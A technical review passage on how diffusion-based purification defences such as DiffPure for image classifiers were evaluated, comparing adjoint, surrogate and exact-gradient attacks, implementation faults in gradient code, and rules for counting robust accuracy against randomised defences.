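Langevin purifiers change an image gradually, starting from the attacked version, whereas DiffPure first adds a small amount of noise in one step and then removes it with a diffusion model. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Nie, Guo and colleagues reported that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier behind DiffPure kept 70.64% robust accuracy, about five points more than the best adversarially trained classifier in their comparison that used the same architecture and no extra training data. They tried to improve on earlier evaluations by using the adjoint method, which in theory gives the gradient of the whole purifier. In 2023, Lee and Kim instead computed the gradient through a shortened copy of DiffPure, and robust accuracy fell to 46.84%.

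### Adding noise and removing it

In a diffusion model, noise builds up over a time t that runs from 0, the original image, to 1, pure noise. DiffPure takes the attacked image $x_a$ only to an early time t\*, which requires a single operation:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I), \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}.$$

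The function β sets how fast the noise builds up. It commonly rises from 0.1 to 20, which makes α about 0.90 at t = 0.1. Nie and colleagues used this time as t\* for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The noise in each colour value is then a little over five times the attacker's budget.

To return to time 0, the purifier solves a stochastic differential equation, which describes continuous change under a systematic drift and random noise:

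$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\big[x + 2\,s_\theta(x,t)\big]\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w}.$$

Time runs backwards here, so dt is negative, and $d\bar{w}$ is the random part. The network $s_\theta$ estimates the score, as in ADP, but it also receives t and can adjust to how noisy the image still is. A computer has to solve the equation in steps of some size h:

$$x_{t-h} = x_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)h\big[x_t + 2\,s_\theta(x_t,t)\big] + \sqrt{\beta(t)h}\;z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

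With h = 0.001, a CIFAR-10 image goes through 100 denoising steps. On a V100 graphics card, one classification took 10.56 seconds, 190 times as long as the classifier alone.

t\* must be large enough for the noise to remove the perturbation but small enough to preserve the content of the image. Raising t\* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% but raised robust accuracy under BPDA from 77.43% to 81.40%. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy rose and then fell as t\* increased. Choosing t\* by robust accuracy makes the choice depend on the attack, because noise that merely spoils the attacker's gradient also raises the measured accuracy.

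### What the two theorems establish

Nie and colleagues support the design with two theorems. The first compares the distribution of clean images with that of adversarial images after both have received noise up to time t. Call these distributions $p_t$ and $q_t$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, can only shrink:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{KL}(p_t \| q_t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\, D_F(p_t \| q_t) \le 0 .$$

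The Fisher divergence $D_F$ compares the slopes of the two log-probabilities and is never negative. Nie and colleagues conclude that increasing noise gradually removes the perturbation.

The theorem does not imply that the perturbation is gone by time t\*. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7, while the noise at t\* = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 0.17 in any one direction. The noisy versions of the clean and attacked images are therefore centred about ten standard deviations apart. Someone who knew both images could almost always tell which one a noisy version came from, even though the noise in each pixel is much larger than the perturbation. The denoising network isn't given the two images, but its input still contains the information that separates them.

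The second theorem bounds the distance between the clean image x and the purified image $\hat{x}(0)$, with a chosen probability:

$$\|\hat{x}(0)-x\| \le \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C + \gamma(t^*)\,C_s, \qquad \gamma(t^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds .$$

C depends on the number of colour values and the chosen probability, and $C_s$ bounds the size of the score. Both terms after ‖δ‖ grow with t\*, which is the reason given for keeping t\* small. But the bound is lowest at t\* = 0, where the purifier leaves the image unchanged. For CIFAR-10 at t\* = 0.1, the middle term alone is more than seven times the largest norm the perturbation can have. The bound therefore cannot show that purification brings the image closer to the clean one. Neither theorem involves the classifier, so the claim of robustness rests on the experiments.

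### The original evaluation

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 test images with the standard AutoAttack and with its version for random defences, which uses only APGD with two losses. For the second attack, they averaged each gradient over 20 purification runs. They reported the lower of the two accuracies, which was 70.64% on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, and 40.93% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 at a budget of 4/255.

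The DiffPure paper used BPDA with EOT only to compare DiffPure with earlier purifiers. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 81.40% under this attack, 11 points higher than under AutoAttack, which was already a sign that BPDA was a poor test of this defence.

Nie and colleagues also ran some of the checks that Croce and colleagues recommend. Square Attack left 85.42% accuracy. It did not beat the white-box attack, and they took this as evidence that DiffPure did not depend on hidden gradients. This is weak evidence for a random purifier, because Square Attack keeps a change to the image if the classifier's scores get worse. DiffPure's noise changes the scores from one query to the next, so the attack can reject useful changes and keep useless ones. AutoAttack examples computed on the classifier alone left 89.58% accuracy, which is no lower than clean accuracy. Like the images transferred to SODEF,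 these examples may have crossed the classifier's decision boundary by too little to remain misclassified after the noise was added.

### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues could not store the internal values of every denoising step in DiffPure, so they obtained the gradient by solving a second differential equation. Engineers had long used this technique, called the adjoint method, for ordinary differential equations, which have no random part. *Scalable Gradients for Stochastic Differential Equations* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2020) extended it to equations with a random part.

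1. Run the purifier forwards. Keep the purified image and the random seed, and discard everything in between.
2. Compute the gradient v of the loss with respect to the purified image.
3. Solve the purifier's equation in the opposite direction, from time 0 to t\*, with the same noise. This reconstructs the discarded images one after another.
4. At each reconstructed image, update the gradient using the Jacobian of the drift f:

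$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} v, \qquad f(x,t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\big[x+2\,s_\theta(x,t)\big].$$

Nie and colleagues print this equation without the minus sign, apparently by mistake. Their experiments used a software library with its own implementation, so the misprint may not have affected the results.

Memory use stays constant however many steps the purifier takes, because the method does not store the path. Li and colleagues reconstruct the noise from a single seed. They prove that the computed gradient converges to the true one as the step size goes to zero. But the true gradient here is that of the continuous equation, and DiffPure classifies the result of 100 separate steps.

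At any practical step size, the reconstructed images differ from those the purifier actually produced. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2020) analysed this error for ordinary differential equations in *Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE*. The solver treats the forward and backward paths as separate problems, and they showed that its errors generally do not cancel.

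A quantity that shrinks by 10% per step shows the effect. The solver multiplies it by 0.9 at each forward step, then reverses the sign of the change and multiplies by 1.1 at each backward step. One step in each direction gives 0.99 of the original value, so after 100 steps each way the solver recovers only 37% of it. With ten times as many steps, each ten times smaller, it recovers 90%. The method is poorly suited to purifiers because they are meant to pull neighbouring images together, so solving the equation backwards pushes them apart. In the 100-step example, a rounding error in the final value grows about 14,000-fold on the way back.

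The gradient in this example would still be correct, because the rate of shrinking is the same at every value. But a neural network's Jacobian depends on the image, so Jacobians computed along the wrong path are incorrect.

Nie and colleagues tested the adjoint gradient on a one-dimensional problem with a known answer and found that the error fell steadily as the step size shrank. Because their data were Gaussian, the drift was linear and its derivative was the same everywhere, so the test could not detect errors caused by a wrongly reconstructed path. They also reduced DiffPure's step size from 0.001 to 0.0001 and found that robust accuracy barely changed, which suggests that step size does not fully explain what Lee and Kim found.

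### A shorter purifier for the gradient

Lee and Kim avoided the adjoint method by building a surrogate process. The surrogate has the same noise level t\* and the same network as DiffPure but takes larger denoising steps. With steps of 0.005, it reaches time 0 in 20 steps instead of 100, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. The attacker uses the surrogate to create the adversarial example, and the evaluator classifies the result with the full defence.

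Each experiment used the same random set of 512 CIFAR-10 images, with 200 PGD steps and 20 purification runs per gradient, for a total of about two million purification runs. Even with only 30 network evaluations per run, one experiment would have occupied an A100 graphics card for almost ten days.

The table gives their results at a budget of 8/255. The second purifier denoises by solving an ordinary differential equation in ten steps, so its only randomness is the noise added at the start.

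| Purifier | Gradient | Denoising steps in the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 100 steps | BPDA | None | 81.45% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Adjoint | 100 | 74.38% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Surrogate | 4 | 62.93% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Surrogate | 10 | 50.12% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Surrogate | 20 | 46.84% |
| Ordinary equation, 10 steps | Adjoint | 10 | 70.47% |
| Ordinary equation, 10 steps | Surrogate | 4 | 36.41% |
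| Ordinary equation, 10 steps | Exact | 10 | 35.96% |

Even the four-step surrogate gave the attacker more useful gradients than the adjoint method, which nominally covered all 100 steps. At 46.84% robust accuracy, DiffPure also lost its apparent lead over adversarial training, since the best comparable classifier in the original paper had 65.24% on Nie and colleagues' subset of images.

The results for the purifier based on an ordinary differential equation give the clearest evidence about the adjoint method itself. Lee and Kim could backpropagate through all ten steps of that purifier, and replacing the adjoint gradient with the exact one reduced accuracy by 34.51 points. The defence and its budget stayed the same, so the adjoint gradient had made the attack much weaker. Using a four-step surrogate gave an accuracy within half a point of the exact gradient's result.

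A surrogate can work because it and the full purification process approximate the same differential equation. If the score changes little over a short interval, one step of 0.005 moves the image about as far as five steps of 0.001, and the Jacobians are similar too. Suppose each small step shrinks some difference between two images by 1%. After 100 steps, 36.6% of the difference remains. Twenty steps of 5% leave 35.8% and four steps of 25% leave 31.6%, while BPDA with the identity would leave 100%.

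The randomness doesn't have to match from run to run either. The sum of five small draws of Gaussian noise has the same distribution as one draw with five times the variance. The attacker cannot predict the draws at test time, and only needs a gradient that is right on average over many runs.

The approximation still weakens the attack. DiffPure's measured accuracy fell each time the surrogate became more like the defence, from 62.93% to 50.12% to 46.84%. Lee and Kim stopped at 20 steps because of memory limits, and accuracy would probably have fallen further with more steps.

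These measurements also suggest that the random denoising may help less than it first appeared to. Under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, Nie and colleagues had measured robust accuracy of 39.86% for the ordinary-equation version and 70.64% for DiffPure, and suggested that randomness explained much of the difference. Lee and Kim found a gap of only 11 points, between 35.96% and 46.84%. The comparison is rough because the two ordinary-equation purifiers used different step sizes, but much of the original gap may have come from worse gradients through the random version.

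### BPDA and DISCO

Lee and Kim measured 81.45% robust accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA, almost exactly what Nie and colleagues had reported. They ran their BPDA attack for 100 steps, half as many as their PGD attack, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 35 points between the two attacks. As with Langevin purification, the identity function doesn't capture which parts of the perturbation survive purification.

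BPDA can fail just as badly against a defence without a long random loop, such as DISCO. DISCO uses a local implicit module, a network that estimates the original colour of each pixel from the image around it. Its designers measured 47.18% accuracy under BPDA. When Lee and Kim backpropagated through the complete defence and ran the standard version of AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 0%.

DISCO's original evaluation used BPDA by choice, since nothing about the defence required an approximate gradient. The evaluators of DiffPure had to approximate because exact backpropagation did not fit in memory with the software they used.

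### Why AutoAttack can be weaker against a random defence

AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, nearly 17 points more than PGD with EOT did. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of such general-purpose attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. In another experiment, which helps to separate these causes, Lee and Kim gave both the attack and the defence only five denoising steps, so memory was no longer a reason to approximate the purifier. PGD still generally found more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and its advantage grew as they added more noise before denoising.

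APGD's automatic step sizes probably explain part of this. APGD halves its step size when the best loss stops improving, then returns to the image with the highest loss so far. That image is the best one found if the classifier is deterministic, but with a random purifier each loss also depends on the random numbers drawn in that run. A mediocre image can therefore get a higher loss than better images found later. APGD then returns to the mediocre image and takes smaller steps from there. PGD with a fixed step size doesn't compare losses, so this randomness can't shrink its steps or send it back to an earlier image.

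Results for other purifiers suggest that more averaging can fix this. Against ADP, AutoAttack with 20 runs per gradient did much worse than PGD, but Croce and colleagues' APGD attack, which averaged 200 runs, did about as well as PGD. On Du and colleagues' Langevin purifier, APGD matched PGD with only 20 runs. Automatic step sizes therefore weaken attacks on random defences when the noise in the loss is large compared with the progress made in a step, but not always.

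### The recommendations and later evidence

Lee and Kim advised evaluators to backpropagate directly through the purifier, or through a surrogate if the full process does not fit in memory. Later work supports their preference for direct backpropagation over BPDA and the adjoint method, but also shows that a surrogate can miss many adversarial examples. *ADBM* (2024) describes a stronger attack and applies it to DiffPure with a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16. The attack reduced accuracy to 45.83%, compared with 51.13% under Lee and Kim's method and the 71.29% that Nie and colleagues had reported. Attacks with exact gradients later reduced DiffPure's accuracy further, so the 46.84% measured with the smaller classifier is no longer a good estimate of its robustness.

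An attacker can also get around the memory problem with gradient checkpointing, which Zhuang and colleagues had already applied to differential equations in 2020. Their method was for equations without noise, but an attacker can store the noise as well. The main remaining reason to use a surrogate is to save time.

A surrogate's effectiveness also depends on which parts of the defence it keeps. Lee and Kim used six surrogates to attack their own purifier, which adds and removes noise at three successive strengths. The three surrogates that included all three strengths reduced accuracy to between 55.82% and 56.80%. Those that used only the strongest noise reduced it to between 60.16% and 62.73%, even with at least as many denoising steps at that strength. Lee and Kim reported the lowest figure, which is sensible practice for any evaluator who cannot compute the exact gradient. If they had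 tried only the least effective surrogate, the defence would have looked about seven points more robust.

The same dependence appeared on ImageNet, where they varied how many times the purifier added and removed noise. Against a purifier that did this once, an attack that also did it once left 19.84% accuracy, while one that did it twice left 26.84%. Against a purifier that did it twice, the matching attack was again stronger, leaving 25.00% compared with 27.85% for the attack that did it once. These attacks used only 20 PGD steps, so all four figures may be too high.

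Their other main recommendation, to use PGD with EOT instead of AutoAttack for diffusion purifiers, is too simple as a general rule. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) compared the two attacks on adversarially trained classifiers and on purifiers. Adversarial training did better under PGD with EOT, and purification did better under AutoAttack. Running only one attack therefore favours one type of defence, so a fair comparison has to run both and take the lower accuracy for each defence. AutoAttack also broke DISCO completely, which is another reason to keep both.

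The older results still influenced how defenders tested their work. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) cites earlier AutoAttack and BPDA figures as evidence that diffusion purifiers withstand most attacks, and treats PGD with EOT as the hard case. Its attack averages gradients over five purification runs, compared with 20 in Lee and Kim's, and the standard PGD version uses a fixed five denoising steps. Five runs may be enough for some purifiers, since Nie and colleagues had found that DiffPure's ℓ∞ accuracy stopped falling at about five. However, they measured this with the less accurate adjoint gradients.

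## DiffPure attacked with exact gradients

Lee and Kim's surrogate covered at most 20 of DiffPure's 100 denoising steps because a longer one did not fit in memory. From 2023 onwards, several groups tried to backpropagate through all 100. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, most of their attacks left between 43% and 48% robust accuracy, close to Lee and Kim's 46.84%. Other attacks with nominally exact gradients left as little as 35% or as much as 62%. All the attacks targeted the same purifier, but they differed in their code, the number of test images and the rule for counting a success.

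### DiffAttack's loss on intermediate images

*DiffAttack* (2023) starts from the view that gradients vanish or explode as they pass through the purifier's many steps. The usual attack loss measures only the classifier's final answer, so its gradient has to pass through the whole purifier to reach the input. DiffAttack compares images at intermediate steps rather than placing extra classifiers there, because a classifier trained on clean images gives poor guidance on noisy ones, and training one for each noise level would take too much computation.

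For any time t up to t\*, let $x_t$ be the input with noise added up to that time, and let $x'_t$ be the purifier's partly denoised image when it gets back to the same time. If the purifier works as intended, the two look alike. DiffAttack adds a deviated-reconstruction loss, which pushes them apart:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dev}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{dev}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\,w(t)\;\mathbb{E}\, d(x_t, x'_t)\,\big].$$

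Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss, d is a distance between images, w(t) weights each time and λ is 1. The attack samples times uniformly from the whole process, which worked better than sampling only early or only late steps. The image after ten denoising steps depends on the input through ten Jacobians instead of 100, so this loss can still give the attacker a direction when the classifier's gradient has vanished.

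That direction may not be useful, because an image can change a lot without changing class. *DiffAttack* supports the loss with a theorem about total variation, a distance between probability distributions. The theorem bounds the distance between the distributions of $x_t$ and $x'_t$ by a sum that grows with the score network's error, and the paper concludes that pushing the images apart makes the network less accurate. But total variation cannot exceed 1, and one term of the bound is already about 1.4 for a perturbation that uses the full CIFAR-10 budget. That term depends only on the sizes of the perturbation and the noise, so the bound holds however small the network's error is, and the evidence for the loss has to come from experiments.

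DiffAttack saves memory by backpropagating through the purifier one segment at a time. This is gradient checkpointing, which the attack on the Langevin purifier also used. Memory use stayed nearly constant up to 1,000 steps. An attack that kept the whole computation in memory could not reach 30 steps with 16 images at a time.

Checkpointing also let evaluators use exact gradients to attack purifiers built on DDPMs, diffusion models that work in discrete steps. The adjoint method doesn't apply to these purifiers because they don't solve a differential equation. One of them had 75.00% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA and 54.69% under DiffAttack.

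### How firm the 46.88% is

DiffAttack ran against DiffPure inside AutoAttack, using 100 steps and averaging each gradient over 20 purification runs. On CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet-28-10 classifier, it lowered robust accuracy to 46.88%, from the 70.64% that Nie and colleagues had measured with the adjoint method. Robust accuracy fell from 71.29% to 45.31% with the larger WideResNet-70-16, and from 40.93% to 28.13% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The gap was smaller at half the CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, where robust accuracy with the smaller classifier was 82.81% under the adjoint attack and 71.88% under DiffAttack.

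These figures may come from only 64 images, although *DiffAttack* describes using 512 images and averaging over three random seeds. All nine accuracies that it gives for DiffPure under its own attack are, to two decimals, whole multiples of 1/64. For example, 46.88% is 30/64 and 45.31% is 29/64. Averages over three runs on 512 images would almost never all be multiples of 1/64. At an accuracy near 47%, testing on 64 images instead of 512 raises the standard error, the typical error from testing a random sample, from about two percentage points to six.

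It is also unclear whether the gradients were exact. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports that DiffAttack kept the adjoint method when it attacked DiffPure. If this is right, the 46.88% result came from adding an extra loss to an attack that still used an inaccurate gradient.

### Plain PGD through all 100 steps

*ADBM* (2024) proposes a purifier, a diffusion model fine-tuned to turn noisy adversarial images directly into clean ones. To compare this purifier fairly with DiffPure, the paper first looks for a reliable attack. It uses ordinary PGD with only the classification loss and backpropagates through the full purifier with checkpointing. The attack takes 200 steps and averages each gradient over 20 purification runs, for a total of 4,000 runs per image.

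This reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 45.83%, with a spread of 1.27 points over three repeats on 512 images. Averaging 40 runs per gradient gave 45.64%, and doubling the number of steps gave 46.16%. More computation of the same kind evidently would not have strengthened the attack, although a different attack might still lower the accuracy further.

*ADBM* proposes a replacement for DiffPure and claims an average gain of 4.4 points over it on CIFAR-10, so a low figure for DiffPure helps its case. But other groups with no rival purifier to promote found similar figures for DiffPure.

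Experiments with the same attack also provide good evidence on whether gradients vanish in a diffusion purifier. They varied the number of denoising steps for two samplers, which are procedures for removing the noise. The original sampler adds fresh noise at every step, while DDIM adds none and can therefore take much larger steps. Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

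| Denoising steps | DDIM | Original random sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.80%, 41.41% | 17.58%, not measured |
| 5 | 92.38%, 42.16% | 68.75%, 31.25% |
| 10 | 92.18%, 41.02% | 84.77%, 41.02% |
| 100 | 93.50%, 41.21% | 90.49%, 45.83% |

With DDIM, a purifier that denoises in one step is as robust as one that takes 100. The gradient through one step is easy to compute. If the gradient through 100 steps had vanished or become mostly noise, the attack would have failed more often and the 100-step purifier would have looked more robust. The equal robustness is hard to reconcile with DiffAttack's premise that the attacker needs a second loss to overcome vanishing gradients.

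The original sampler gets worse with fewer steps mainly because it no longer produces recognisable images. At 100 steps, its extra randomness adds less than five points of robust accuracy, below the 11 points Lee and Kim found.

Exact gradients also changed the findings on how much noise a purifier should add. Nie and colleagues had found that robust accuracy was highest at a moderate noise level. *DiffAttack* found the same, and argued that adding less noise shortens the process and makes its gradients easier to compute. In *ADBM*'s experiments with exact gradients, robust accuracy kept rising as the purifier added more noise, while clean accuracy kept falling.

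### Errors in code that was meant to be exact

Checkpointing gives the true gradient only if the backward pass exactly repeats the purifier's forward computation. Liu and colleagues (2025), who studied the role of randomness in diffusion purification, used checkpointing and still measured 62.11% robust accuracy for DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10, 15 percentage points higher than Lee and Kim had found with an approximation.

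Kassis and colleagues examined why such attacks fell short and built a corrected gradient module, DiffGrad. They describe four faults that affect attacks on DiffPure and a fifth that does not, which is missing gradients in purifiers that use the original input to guide each step.

The simplest fault is averaging the gradient over too few purification runs. Random error in the gradient flips the sign of its smaller entries, and PGD then moves those pixels the wrong way. For one CIFAR-10 image, Kassis and colleagues computed the averaged gradient 20 times at each sample size and measured how much the results varied. The variation kept falling until about 64 runs per gradient, while most earlier attacks had used 10 to 20. Standard attack software purifies copies of the image one after another. At 17 seconds each, 128 runs would take 36 minutes. DiffGrad purifies the copies in parallel and takes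 53 seconds.

However, an attack with a more accurate gradient doesn't necessarily find more adversarial examples. In *ADBM*, averaging the gradient over 40 runs per step instead of 20 didn't improve the attack, probably because it took 200 steps. The random errors in successive steps are independent, so a long attack averages over them anyway. An attack with only ten steps benefits more from averaging within each step.

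The second fault is a mismatch between the forward and backward passes in the time t, which the denoising network receives along with the image. The torchsde library, widely used for stochastic differential equations, converts the starting time to its own number format before counting down. Checkpointing code that counts down in ordinary floating-point numbers gets slightly different times because the two formats round differently. The backward pass then evaluates the network at times it never received on the forward pass, so the Jacobians are for steps that the purifier did not take.

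In a test on one image, Kassis and colleagues compared the gradients with and without this error. The difference was more than 90% as long as the correct gradient once the noise time reached 0.03, and 100% as long at DiffPure's setting of 0.1. They concluded that the faulty gradient was nearly at right angles to the correct one, but their measurement doesn't establish this. Two gradients of equal length at right angles would give 141%. A result of 100% could mean that the gradients are equally long and 60 degrees apart, or that the faulty gradient has shrunk almost to zero. Shrinking wouldn't affect PGD if the signs stayed the same, so the share of wrong signs would have been a more informative measure. Kassis and colleagues say only that earlier attacks probably used this library, so it's uncertain whose results the error affected.

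The third fault, failing to reproduce the random noise, does little harm for DiffPure. As with Langevin steps, the noise does not appear in the Jacobian, so code that stores every intermediate image evaluates each Jacobian at the right image even if it draws new noise. The noise matters more in purifiers whose guidance depends on it. Kassis and colleagues also found that graphics software may use a different convolution routine when it recomputes a step, but this changed the gradient by less than one part in 10,000.

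The last fault is in the published code of DiffHammer, a 2024 attack that used a surrogate. In Lee and Kim's method, the attacker runs the shortened purifier forwards and backpropagates through that same run. Kassis and colleagues found that DiffHammer's code instead ran the purifier forwards with small steps, then backpropagated through images from that run as though the steps had been twice as long. The chain rule requires each Jacobian to start where the next one ends, and these did not. The resulting gradient differed from a correctly computed surrogate gradient by about the length of the correct gradient. Some of that difference may be harmless, because a run with longer steps passes through different images and would give a somewhat different gradient even without the error.

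An evaluator can catch most of these errors by checking, as Kassis and colleagues did for DiffGrad, that the recomputed image exactly matches the stored one at every step of the backward pass. This check would reveal mismatched times, noise or step sizes, but not whether the attack averaged over enough runs.

### From 62.11% to 48.05%

Kassis and colleagues used DiffGrad to lower DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.05%, from the 62.11% reported by Liu and colleagues. They ran AutoAttack on 256 images for only ten steps, with 128 purification runs per gradient, and classified each final image after a single purification run.

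The corrected code may not account for all 14 points, because the new attack also used more computation. Liu and colleagues' setup, as Kassis and colleagues reproduced it elsewhere in the paper, took 20 steps with ten runs per gradient, or 200 purification runs per image, compared with 1,280 in the new attack. A second comparison kept the 20 steps and ten runs. It also used a stricter test that Liu and colleagues had introduced, in which an image counts as broken if any of 20 final runs is misclassified. Accuracy fell from 56.25% to 30.86%. Since the amount of computation was the same, most of that 25-point gap probably comes from the code, whichever of the faults was responsible.

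In 2026, Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure with the checkpointing method they also used on the Langevin purifier. They saved the adversarial images and tested them separately. Accuracy was 45.69% with a single purification run and 42.75% with the classifier's scores averaged over 50 runs. They also retested DiffAttack on the same 510 images and obtained 55.49% and 61.57% respectively, well above its published 46.88%.

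The table puts these results together. WRN stands for WideResNet.

| Attack | Classifier | Images | Steps | Runs per gradient | Runs per test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DiffAttack*, as published | WRN-28-10 | 512 stated | 100 | 20 | 1 | 46.88% |
| DiffAttack, retested by Du and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 510 | 100 | 20 | 1 | 55.49% |
| DiffAttack, retested by Du and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 510 | 100 | 20 | 50, averaged | 61.57% |
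| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 256 | 10 | 128 | 1 | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 510 | 100 | 20 | 1 | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 510 | 100 | 20 | 50, averaged | 42.75% |
| *DiffAttack*, as published | WRN-70-16 | 512 stated | 100 | 20 | 1 | 45.31% |
| *ADBM* | WRN-70-16 | 512, three repeats | 200 | 20 | Not stated | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 256 | Up to 100 | 10 | 1 after every step | 35.16% |

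### Differences that gradients do not explain

With the smaller classifier and one final test run, the published figures of 46.88%, 48.05% and 45.69% are statistically indistinguishable, because the standard error is about three percentage points for 256 images and two for 510. Lee and Kim's 46.84% falls in the same range, so exact gradients show no clear advantage over a good surrogate on this classifier. Kassis and colleagues claim a lead of 0.23 points over the surrogate and rightly don't read much into it, but they are comparing their result with a figure of 48.28%, and Lee and Kim's best attack was stronger than that.

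Exact gradients do appear to help against the larger classifier. *ADBM* reports accuracy of 51.13% under Lee and Kim's method and 45.83% under exact gradients. Kassis and colleagues attacked the majority label of ten runs and measured accuracy of 43.75% with the surrogate and 39.45% with exact gradients. They call this unequivocal proof, although the gap is 11 of 256 images. The two independent comparisons are more convincing together, and suggest that accuracy on this classifier is four or five points higher when the attacker uses the surrogate instead of exact gradients.

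Kassis and colleagues' 35.16% is more than ten points below the result in *ADBM* for the same classifier, even though their attack used fewer steps and fewer runs per gradient. The rule for counting successes probably explains most of the gap. Kassis and colleagues tested the image once after every attack step and stopped at the first mistake, which gives the attacker up to 100 chances. If an image is misclassified in only 2% of purification runs and the attack never raises that rate, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 tests is still 87%. The evaluator would probably record a successful attack, although the defence classifies the saved image correctly in 98% of runs.

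Du and colleagues criticise evaluations that count an attack as successful the first time the defence fails, which may partly explain why DiffAttack did much worse in their retest. The DiffAttack paper describes a more careful procedure, in which the attack keeps working on misclassified images because one mistake is weak evidence of how often the defence fails. But the evaluator still has to choose which image to count at the end. If the published figure of 46.88% is based on 64 images, its standard error of six points could also account for much of the gap between it and the 55.49% in the retest.

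Averaging over 50 runs raised accuracy under DiffAttack from 55.49% to 61.57% but lowered it under Du and colleagues' own exact-gradient attack from 45.69% to 42.75%. Averaging can have either effect because it turns each image's error rate into something close to a yes or no. An image that the defence mislabels in 30% of runs counts as 0.3 of an error in a single-run test but usually as no error after averaging, while one mislabelled in 70% of runs usually goes from 0.7 of an error to a full one. DiffAttack had apparently left many images mislabelled in fewer than half of runs, and the exact-gradient attack had pushed more of them past half. Averaging also raised clean accuracy, from 89.00% to 93.33%, so a weaker defence does not explain the fall to 42.75%.

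The lowest figure in the table for the average behaviour of DiffPure with the smaller classifier is therefore 42.75%. This is three points below the single-run figure for the same images, and the difference is not due to gradient quality.

### Whether special losses help

Du and colleagues attribute DiffAttack's weakness to its extra loss, but their retest supports this only indirectly. They ran DiffAttack in its own code, so the 19-point gap between the two attacks could come from the loss, the gradients or both. The gap was wider against a DDPM purifier, where DiffAttack left 67.65% accuracy after averaging and their attack left 35.29%.

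Kassis and colleagues separated the two causes by reimplementing DiffAttack with DiffGrad, so that it and the plain attack used the same gradient code but different losses. DiffPure with the larger CIFAR-10 classifier kept 39.45% accuracy against both attacks under a majority vote of ten runs. Against a guided purifier, DiffAttack succeeded on six more of 256 images than the plain attack. It did clearly worse on ImageNet, with a vision transformer as the classifier and a vote of eight runs, leaving 42.21% accuracy compared with the plain attack's 32.81%.

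They explain this with a theorem that an exact gradient already steers the purifier's output towards images the classifier gets wrong, which would make a separate loss for that purpose redundant. The extra loss can also weaken the attack in a simpler way, because the attack adds the gradients of the classification and reconstruction losses and keeps only the sign of the sum. If the classification gradient at one pixel is −0.2 and the reconstruction gradient is +0.5, the sum is positive, so the attack raises the pixel's value, although lowering it would have made a misclassification more likely. Part of the perturbation budget is then used on changes to the image that don't affect its class.

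The same arithmetic explains how the loss could have helped in 2023. If the classification gradient is badly wrong, as it is with the adjoint method, even a rough direction from the intermediate images may improve on it. DiffAttack's large gain over Nie and colleagues' attack is therefore consistent with it having no advantage when the gradient is correct.

DiffHammer also changes how the attack uses its gradients, and it did no better in the same comparison. On DiffPure, DiffHammer with DiffGrad broke three more images than the plain attack, but on the guided purifier it did considerably worse. Croce and colleagues advise trying several losses, so an evaluator can still run such attacks alongside the plain one. But *ADBM* and Du and colleagues both reached their results with the classification loss alone, so a lower figure should be attributed to a new loss only if it beats that baseline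 with the same gradient code, images and test.

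## Counting successes against a defence that gives random answers

With a random purifier, the classifier may label the same attacked image a ship on one run and a frog on the next. The evaluator has to decide how many times to purify the image and how many wrong labels count as a successful attack. This choice can affect the measured robustness as much as the gradient does. With the same attack code, DiffPure in front of the larger CIFAR-10 classifier has a robust accuracy of 17% under one rule and 39% under another.

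### Four measures of robust accuracy

Suppose an evaluator attacks S images and purifies each of them N times.

- Single-run robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly after one purification run.
- Average robust accuracy is the share of all S × N runs that end in the correct label.
- Worst-case robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly in every one of the N runs.
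- Majority-vote robust accuracy is the share of images for which the true label is the most common of the N labels.

If $a_{ij}$ is 1 when run i on image j ends in a wrong label and 0 otherwise, then

$$R_{\text{avg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{SN}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{ij}, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = 1 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\max_i a_{ij}.$$

If the classifier mislabels an image in 20% of runs, the chance that at least one of ten runs fails is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, while the chance that six or more fail is 0.6%. The image therefore usually counts as broken in a worst-case test and almost never in a majority vote.

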